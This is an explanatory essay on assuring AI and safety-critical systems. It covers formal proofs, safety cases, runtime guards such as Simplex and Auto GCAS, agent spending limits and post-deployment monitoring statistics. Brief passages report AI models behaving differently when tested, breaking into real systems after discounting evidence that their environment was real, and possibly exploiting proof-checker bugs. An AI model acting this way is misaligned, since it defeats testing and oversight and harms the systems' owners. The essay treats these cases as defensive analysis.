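Testing could never establish this, because the number of possible files only 100 bytes long has 241 digits.

The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me describes an attempt to break the program. Its author removed the proofs, so that an AI agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and told the agent to attack it. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program 105 million times on inputs meant to make it fail. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that opens archive files, for which nobody had written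 a theorem. A 156-byte file that falsely declared an enormous size made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that all Lean programs use and that proofs about them assume is correct.

The theorem alone would also be true of a program that did nothing, because such a program would return every file unchanged. The project has other proofs about the compression format, but a manager told only that the program was "proved correct" wouldn't know which properties had been proved.

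Some projects publish the assumptions behind their proofs. seL4 is the core of an operating system and has about 8,700 lines of code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind its proof. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, its proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and that about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also don't rule out timing leaks, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes. With this list, a reviewer can concentrate on a few small parts instead of reading everything.

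### The Riemann hypothesis

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most projects. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

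On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading that many pages once would take about four years of full-time work.

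The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one, according to two independent comparison tools.
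4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers by different people in different programming languages.

One of these checkers accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Using several proof checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unasked, but still built a checker that has been formally proved not to accept false proofs, as long as standard set theory is consistent.

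Computers did nearly all the work in checks 2 to 4. But no program could settle whether the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, so experts in Lean and number theory had to read it.

### Stating the right thing

Formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", according to Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*. The mathematics blog Xena gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean also allows a, b and c to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ equals 0³. The statement compiles, but it is false, so it cannot be proved.

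The mistake is harder to notice when the statement is too weak, because the proof then succeeds. Suppose the pump's engineers prove that "whenever the overdose alarm is sounding, the motor is off". This would be true even of a pump that gave overdoses without sounding the alarm.

People can also assume that a proof covers more than its authors say. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary of that conjecture. Anyone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that a computer had checked the main result.

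The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually trustworthy. It is part of Mathlib, where many people have used the definitions behind it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal version well over a year before the hypothesis was proved, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. The statement in the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is less trustworthy. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them.

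Safety engineers are usually worse off than either group of mathematicians, because no library contains an agreed definition of harm to a patient. But it is reasonable to have people read a specification, because it is much shorter than the proof, it doesn't change while they read it, and several experts can debate it for weeks before anyone uses the system.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend this kind of proof from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for systems with three components:

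- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For an AI system that sets the pump's dose, the world model would predict how much of the drug builds up in different patients. The specification might say that the chance of a dangerous level must stay below one in a million. The verifier would then have to show, for every patient the model covers, that

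chance of a dangerous level, according to the world model ≤ 1/1,000,000

Where a full proof is impossible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an estimated upper limit on the chance of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough confidence for the most dangerous systems. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a better theory, failures fell to less than 0.4% per decade.

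The comparison is encouraging for the pump, since the body processes a drug in fairly regular ways. It is less encouraging for a general-purpose assistant, whose world model would have to account for people changing their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, so that a record of a million safe miles may no longer apply. A world model based on the drivers' old behaviour may no longer apply either.

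Bloomfield and Rushby call the approach "speculative" and doubt that anyone can currently understand AI components as well as it would require. Yu's survey of research on world models, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), raises a related difficulty, although it isn't a critique of Guaranteed Safe AI. Yu finds that accurate predictions aren't enough to make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. A dosing model could be right about 99% of patients but wrong about those with failing kidneys, who would be in danger even though the certificate was valid.

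Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Such a demonstration might persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

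The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who now runs the programme, writes in the May 2026 thesis *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million meant for training AI has gone to verification tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where one of Dalrymple's proposed demonstrations is a formally verified firewall.

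Much of the effort now goes into helping AI produce software with proofs, rather than into a gatekeeper for powerful AI. This goal is less ambitious, but the compression program and the Riemann proof suggest that it is realistic. Ammann still hopes that AI will eventually work safely in areas that now require a human in the loop at every step, with people checking specifications and assumptions instead. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves about a year to find out how far this works outside software.

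### Safety cases for frontier AI

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as *frontier AI*, have started to borrow the safety case without the guarantees. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer could make:

| Argument | What the developer claims | How it can fail |
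|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm, even if it tries | The tests missed an ability |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model | The model or a user gets round them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but won't | It behaves differently outside tests |
| Deference | Trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe | The advisers are wrong |

The inability argument is the easiest to support, but developers can't keep using it as their models improve. A company that once argued its model couldn't help anyone break into a bank may have to argue a year later that its safeguards would stop the model from helping.

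By late 2025, such arguments had become part of some release decisions. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a safety case review before releasing a model that had reached certain dangerous abilities. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI were expected to explain to the regulator why they considered a model's most serious risks acceptable. In a published report, Anthropic judged the risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging its users or developers to be "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the argument.

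These documents set out the reasoning as well as the test results, which makes it easier for outsiders to find weak points. But "very low" gives no number that experience could prove wrong, so such a report falls short of assurance. The developer, which has a product to sell, also usually writes the case, chooses most of the evidence and makes the final decision.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before.

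The government asked a senior lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. This danger had been part of the design for decades, and the safety case was meant to find it. The Royal Air Force's own inquiry noted that the safety case had rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning it might happen to one aircraft in the life of the fleet. Maintenance records, however, showed about 40 leaks a year.

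Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They saw their job as documenting that safety, so they had little reason to look hard for evidence against it. BAE Systems presented the work to its customer as finished although it had left more than 40% of the hazards open. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, supported signing off the case.

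Thirty years of flying without such a fire is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Without other information, it gives only about even odds of another 30 years without one. The fleet had also changed during that time, as the aircraft aged and the air force added air-to-air refuelling. Prior confidence could have strengthened the evidence, but only if it came from a serious search for faults. The Nimrod team's confidence came from the same 30 years, so they in effect counted that evidence twice.

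A frontier AI developer could make the same mistake if it started from the belief that its last model did no great harm. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to remind people that they were looking for risks. He also wanted the cases to be short and easy to understand, and the people who operate the equipment to help write them. Bloomfield and Rushby want someone to argue against each case, so that the people who wrote it have to answer the doubts before they rely on its claim.

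An organisation could also test the reviewers who approve a system. It could remove a subclaim from a finished safety case, or swap in evidence from a different version of the system, and record how often reviewers notice. This would give a catch rate for reviewers, much as planted errors do for the people who oversee the system.

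## Automatic limits that act while the system runs

A safety case can be wrong, as the Nimrod's was. Engineers can rarely build a convincing one for an AI component, because testing can't rule out rare failures. But they can still put a *guard* around the component, which is a simpler, separately built component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a limit.

Engineers call this kind of checking *runtime verification*. It takes much less work than verifying the system in advance, because a guard on the infusion pump only has to check the dose the neural network has just calculated for one patient, not every dose it might calculate.

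### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for a guard is *Simplex*. It has an *advanced controller*, which does the job well but which nobody can fully verify, and a *safety controller*, which is cruder but verified. A *monitor* decides which of them controls the machine. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the machine by the next check.
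3. The monitor tests whether the safety controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the safety controller takes over.

Step 3 is needed because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit the wall, but nothing can stop it in time. A state is *recoverable* if the safety controller, starting there, can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The monitor has to switch controllers before the machine leaves the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to ensure this. Designers set a margin inside the edge of the recoverable states, based on the most the machine could change between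 two checks, and the monitor switches as soon as the machine enters that margin.

They also have to decide when the advanced controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may switch back and forth rapidly, so some systems wait until the machine has reached a particular state or a person has looked at the problem.

The safety controller doesn't need to do the whole job. For a delivery robot, a controller that can only stop the robot may be enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, since the AI can be as capable as its developers can make it but controls the machine only while the monitor allows it to. Developers can also replace the AI without verifying the guard again, because the guard's test doesn't depend on how the AI works. This helps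 when companies update their models every few months.

The accident rate still depends on the quality of the AI. If the AI heads into danger once in 1,000 hours and the guard fails one time in 10,000, an accident happens about once in 10 million hours. If the AI heads into danger every hour, the same guard allows an accident about once in 10,000 hours. Both figures assume that the guard is no more likely than usual to fail when the AI heads into danger. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers can gain modest confidence in this independence but have no feasible way to establish it fully.

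### How far a car travels before it stops

The monitor's test can be a short calculation. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the distance it needs to stop is

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The first term is how far the car travels before the brakes act, and the second is how far it travels while braking. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 6 m/s every second, the results are:

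| Who brakes | Delay | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic guard | 0.2 seconds | 4 m | 33 m | 37 m |
| Person | 1.5 seconds | 30 m | 33 m | 63 m |

If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the guard stops the car 13 metres short of it. The person, braking just as hard with the same brakes, hits it at about 45 km/h.

The formula also gives the distance at which the guard has to act. If the guard checks ten times a second, the car moves 2 metres between checks, so the guard should brake once the obstacle is within about 40 metres. Until then, it does not need to override the driving software.

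But the 40-metre threshold depends on a deceleration of 6 m/s², and on a wet road the car might manage only 3 m/s². A guard that still waited until 40 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h. A designer could assume a wet road every time, but the guard would then start braking at about 73 metres and, on dry days, interrupt many drivers who were in no danger.

### Pulling up before the ground

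In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious student could not respond to the automatic warning to pull up or to an instructor shouting over the radio from another aircraft. At about the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

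In this case, the "advanced controller" was a human pilot. Auto GCAS uses a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft could still clear the ground if it began to recover. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is to level the wings and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training.

The designers had to make sure that pilots would leave the system on. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch it off. The requirements were therefore, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. For a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers counted an intervention as a nuisance if it came more than 1.5 seconds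 before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. With less than 1.5 seconds left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit its F-16s with an American system that prevents collisions with the ground. The head of the Israeli branch of Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory and another developer of the system, had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2020. These counts leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so crash rates per flying hour before and after its introduction would be better evidence. Still, the system addresses the main danger to F-16 pilots, because collisions with the ground have caused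 75% of their deaths. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of those deaths.

Auto GCAS also solves an easier problem than most guards would, because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it beforehand. The system doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft has to fly close to the ground or another aircraft, so pilots have to avoid a crash themselves then.

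### Blocking orders before they reach the market

In stock trading, a similar check moved into software because orders go out too fast for anyone to read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls designed to stop orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). A simple control adds the value of each new order to those already sent and blocks the new order if the total would pass a limit set by people.

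The broker Knight Capital used software that split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market. On 1 August 2012, one of its servers had no working limit and kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician had forgotten to copy new code to that server, and nobody checked. The server's old code had once had a feature that stopped it when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved that feature and never retested the code.

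According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 a second. Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute that staff spent working out what was wrong.

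Even a very high limit would have helped. Knight sent about 19,000 orders for each customer order. At that pace, a separate program set to stop the software at an average of 1,000 per customer order would have done so in less than two and a half minutes. The lessons for other firms in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* include controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

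The rule had required Knight to have such safeguards since 2011. SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate and that it had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost, in the first case under the rule.

Firms still get these limits wrong. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits and others that don't make sure temporary increases end. It also criticises firms that rely on several separate controls without considering them together. If each of a firm's five trading systems is allowed to risk $20 million, the firm could be risking $100 million without anyone having approved that total.

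### Limits for AI agents

An approval prompt makes a person judge each action, but developers can also limit what an AI agent is able to do. Suppose a small company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. It could set these limits:

| Limit | Rule for the agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | It can pay suppliers on a list but can't change the list | It pays the wrong supplier on the list |
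| Isolated environment | Its computer can reach only the accounts and the bank | It damages the accounts |
| Spending cap | The bank refuses payments once they reach £10,000 in a day | It makes many small mistakes |
| Reversible actions | Payments wait 24 hours, during which staff can cancel them | Nobody looks in time |
| Independent check | A separate program matches each payment to a purchase order | The purchase order is wrong |

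These measures limit what the agent's mistakes can cost, but they don't make it more accurate. If someone checks the accounts once a week, the agent can misspend at most £70,000 under the cap before that person can notice. A company that could survive a loss of only £20,000 would need a lower cap or a check every two days. If it ran five such agents, each with its own cap, they could misspend £350,000 a week, so it would also need a cap on their combined spending.

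The limits have to be outside the agent's control. If the company merely instructs the agent not to spend more than £10,000, it is relying on the agent to obey. Grigorev turned on deletion protection after losing his database, but that will stop an agent only if it doesn't have permission to turn the protection off.

Agents are easier to guard than aircraft in one respect, because blocking an agent's action is often safe, while an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A company can usually wait until morning to pay an invoice, for example. But if an agent has moved half of a company's files to a new system, blocking the next step may leave both systems unusable. Before letting an agent start such a task, the company needs a tested way to undo it.

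Some harmful actions also look exactly like useful ones. Deleting a database may be the right thing to do, and no fixed limit can separate the deletions a user wanted from the ones they didn't. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate between an agent and a company's cloud infrastructure that lets a change through only after it passes certain checks. The gate can reliably enforce that procedure, but the checks on whether the change makes sense can still be wrong, as can the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode. Such checks are worth having, but a company should also have fixed limits on how much damage an agent can do when the checks miss a harmful action.

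### Limits that nobody can write

A guard needs a quantity it can measure, such as altitude or money, and a limit that the quantity must not cross. No simple guard can protect the detective inspector from a summary that omits the neighbour's evidence, because "leave out nothing important" can't be expressed as such a limit.

Even a precise limit may cover only part of the harm. Automatic emergency braking is a natural guard for a self-driving car, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current versions did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They also note that San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis obstructing emergency services. A car can block a fire engine without hitting anything, so a guard against collisions wouldn't act.

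Designers can sometimes change a system's task so that a simple limit is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own separate track instead of sharing the road, so it wouldn't need sophisticated AI to recognise other vehicles and pedestrians. The service would be less flexible, but its operator could make a much stronger case for its safety.

### Guards that need AI to see

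Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems into those whose guards engineers can assure and those whose guards themselves depend on AI. A drone that must stay inside a certain block of airspace belongs to the first group, because ordinary navigation equipment can locate it and steer it back. A self-driving car usually belongs to the second, because although its braking formula is easy to verify, the guard also relies on AI to detect obstacles and measure their distance.

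The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's planned movements using the same information would also have had no correct path to check them against. Giving the guard its own sensors would help, but some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so the guard and the driving software might still fail together.

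A monitor can also try to detect inputs that the AI can't handle reliably. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, explain that it is very hard to define correct vision from first principles, so monitors look for indirect signs of trouble. One method records which artificial neurons switch on for the training images. If a new image produces a pattern that isn't in the record, the monitor rejects the AI's answer. This catches unfamiliar images, but it can miss errors the AI makes on scenes that look ordinary.

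### False stops

A guard that makes many checks needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. If a car's guard checks for obstacles ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the car will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. If the car needs the guard only once in 10,000 hours, it will make about 360 false stops for every useful one, and some of those false stops could cause a crash with the car behind.

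How many false stops people will accept depends on how much disruption each one causes. Hobbs and colleagues compare fighter aircraft with lifts. A false fly-up can ruin a mission, whereas a lift door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds. The lift's sensor can therefore reasonably be set to react to almost anything, but pilots would switch off Auto GCAS if it were that sensitive.

A gentler layer in front of the guard can reduce the number of crude interventions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants do this. The normal control system runs the plant, and a second system steps in to keep the plant within safe limits while it continues to operate. An assured shutdown system acts only if both have failed to keep the plant safe. The second system doesn't need as much assurance as the shutdown system, because its main job is to make expensive shutdowns rare.

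A self-driving car could work in a similar way. Suppose its main software recognises a cardboard box and decides to drive over it. The emergency guard can't identify the object, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that also couldn't identify it could change lanes earlier. However, the layers can interfere with each other, and the main software may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger the guard.

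### Guards that aren't there

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The tests lacked the isolation that should have made them safe, and the models' judgement did not make up for it.

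A simple check would probably have revealed the mistake. Before each test, a program inside the test environment could try to reach the internet by several routes, and the test would start only if every attempt failed. This is better than reading the configuration, which shows only what somebody intended the guard to do.

A safeguard can also fail while the system is running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the monitor and the safety controller run correctly in every cycle. If they share an operating system with the advanced controller, one crash can disable all three. Hobbs and colleagues recommend that components send a regular "heartbeat" signal so the system can detect when one has stopped.

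Designers have to choose what happens when an automatic limit fails. Auto GCAS doesn't take over if a system it depends on has failed, since it might fly the aircraft into the ground. That is reasonable because a pilot is on board and can keep flying. An AI agent in an isolated environment should usually stop working if nothing can confirm that the isolation is still in place.

Some faults don't stop a heartbeat, so organisations also need to trigger their guards on purpose to check that they work. The SEC's rule requires brokers to review their controls every year, and Mondaq notes that the chief executive must also certify them annually. If a guard breaks at a random time and only an annual test would reveal it, the firm will operate without it for six months on average. Monthly testing reduces that to about two weeks, but at Knight's rate of loss even one unprotected hour could cost over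 $600 million.

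## Monitoring, sampling and independent audit after deployment

An automatic limit blocks only the harms that its designers knew how to measure, so an AI system can stay within every limit and still give wrong answers that nobody notices at the time. To find these errors later, an organisation needs *structured monitoring*, the collection and review of records with samples, thresholds and responses set in advance.

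Tests before release can't replace monitoring after deployment. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a model's performance drifts as its users and inputs change, and that many harms appear only in use.

### From record to response

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that sorts prostate MRI scans. When the system is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. All other scans go to a radiologist. The paper cites an estimate that such sorting can cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

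Suppose a national programme uses such a system on 400,000 scans a year, and it clears one in eight, or 50,000. No person checks those scans, so monitoring is the only way to learn how many cancers the system misses. The programme's plan might look like this:

| Record or sample | Who reviews it | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scans cleared each day | A program | Below 9% or above 16% | An engineer looks for the cause that day |
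| 60 cleared scans a week, chosen at random | Radiologists | One missed cancer | The safety lead investigates |
| The same random sample | The safety lead | Four missed cancers in a quarter | Automatic clearing stops everywhere |
| All cleared scans of men with metal hip implants | Radiologists | One missed cancer | Automatic clearing stops for these men |
| Cancers that doctors later find in cleared men | A review panel | Each case | The panel checks whether the scan showed the cancer |

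The log for each scan should hold the images, the clinical data, the system's confidence score and the software version. If an update proves faulty, staff can then find every man whom that version cleared and call him back. For AI agents, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends recording the evidence behind each action, any signs of uncertainty and the rule that authorised it. It also recommends monitoring whole sessions, because an agent can go wrong gradually through steps that each look harmless.

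Records also have to last until the harm appears. A doctor might find a missed cancer two years after the scan, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would be far too short here.

The programme should mix the 60 random scans into the radiologists' normal work. If the radiologists knew that the system had cleared a scan, they might trust its verdict, or look less carefully because they expected to find nothing.

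The daily check needs no radiologist. On an average day the system sees about 1,100 scans and clears about 137, and chance alone will rarely push the share cleared outside 9% to 16%. If an update made the system clear 18%, the program would almost certainly raise an alarm the same day. The alarm wouldn't show whether the extra men were healthy, but an engineer would know to investigate. Ordinary computer monitoring would probably miss the change because, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a model can get worse while its processor and memory use stay normal.

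Someone must also be able to act on an alarm. In this plan, the safety lead can stop automatic clearing everywhere, and the radiologist on duty at any hospital should be able to stop it there without asking the vendor. Stopping it everywhere would send about 960 more scans a week to radiologists. At ten minutes each, that is 160 hours of work a week, or four full-time radiologists. If the programme has no spare radiologists, the people running it will be tempted to explain the alarm away.

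Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of tools such as drift monitors, audit logs and automatic release checks, and found that these tools rarely connect a warning to an accountable person and a response. Many of the studies describe designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic use. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies qualified, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

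### How many clean cases are enough

If a system gets a share p of its cases wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after n clean cases, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The answer is very close to

95% upper bound on the error rate = 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, after 300 cases without an error, the programme can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the programme needs about 3,000 such cases. Reviewing them at ten minutes a scan takes 500 hours.

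The sample size needed depends on the error rate and hardly at all on how many cases the system handles. For the national programme, 3,000 scans is 6% of those the system clears in a year. A single hospital with 2,000 scans a year would have 250 cleared scans to check, so it would need 12 years to collect 3,000, even if it reread every one. By then it would have replaced the software several times, and each new version needs new evidence, so hospitals have to pool their results.

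One error raises the number of cases needed:

| Errors in the sample | Random cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,800 |

A good system can easily fail the zero-error test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, a sample of 3,000 cases will contain at least one error 78% of the time. The programme should therefore budget for a larger sample and fix its size in advance, because sampling until the figures look good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

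The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 70%, as the radiologists in the mammography study did at work, the programme needs 3,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 4,300 clean cases.

Even a sound sample can be slow to reveal that a system has deteriorated. Suppose the share of cleared scans that hide a cancer jumps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 at the start of a quarter. Radiologists reading 60 random scans a week will find about 0.6 missed cancers a week, so they'll need nearly seven weeks to find the four that stop automatic clearing. In that time, the system will wrongly clear about 64 men. A lower threshold would stop it sooner but would also cause more needless stops. If the true rate stayed at 1 in 1,000, a threshold of four would stop the system by chance about once in 30 years, so this programme could use a lower threshold.

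### Looking where severe errors are likely

If the system misses a fast-growing cancer in one of every 10,000 scans it clears, or five a year, a random sample of 3,000 of that year's cleared scans has only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them.

Suppose that four of those five men have metal hip implants, which distort the image, and that such men account for 1,000 of the cleared scans. If radiologists reread all 1,000, they see all four cancers with a third of the work. Other scans worth rereading are those that the system only just cleared, those from a new type of machine, and those of men whose blood tests suggest cancer.

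A targeted sample finds only the problems that someone thought to look for. If the severe misses came from one hospital's faulty scanner, rereading the scans of men with implants might reveal none of them. The programme also can't use the error rate among men with implants to estimate the rate for everyone. It therefore needs both a random sample, to estimate the overall error rate and find unexpected problems, and a targeted sample, to find known kinds of severe error.

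Experience alone won't correct users' trust in the system, because severe failures may be too rare, as Kasneci and Kasneci suggest. If 200 hospitals have a total of five severe misses a year, the average hospital will have one every 40 years.

### Testing the reviewers

Airports already measure how well screeners find rare, dangerous items. Software sometimes adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener reports or misses the item, the software displays a message that it wasn't real. The airport can then calculate the screener's catch rate without waiting for real weapons to appear.

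An organisation can plant known errors among an AI system's outputs in the same way. Suppose a bank plants 60 errors among the letters that an AI system drafts, and its reviewers catch 45. Their catch rate is 75%, although with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 84%. If the reviewers also found 30 real errors, the bank can estimate how many there were in total:

total errors ≈ errors found ÷ catch rate = 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

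About ten errors therefore reached customers. At the ends of the range, the estimate would be about six or about 18.

Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A wrong name in capital letters is easy to catch and will make the reviewers look better than they are. Reusing real errors from past letters makes the test fairer. The bank also has to remove the planted errors before any letter goes out.

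Planting errors also changes how often reviewers encounter them. If one letter in 1,000 has a real error and the bank plants one in every 50, its reviewers encounter errors about 20 times as often. This may well help them catch more, since people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. But if the bank then stops planting errors, it can no longer claim a 75% catch rate.

### Checking the assumptions

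Monitoring can also test the assumptions behind a system's assurance case before anybody gets hurt. Safety engineers do this with *safety performance indicators*, measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the case still holds. The Nimrod's safety case treated fuel leaks as very unlikely, and counting the leaks would probably have shown within weeks that this was wrong.

The scan system might depend on hospitals entering blood-test results correctly at least 499 times in 500. By the rule of three, staff could confirm this by checking 1,500 random entries against the laboratory's records and finding no mistakes. If they found ten mistakes, the safety case would need revising even if no patient had been harmed.

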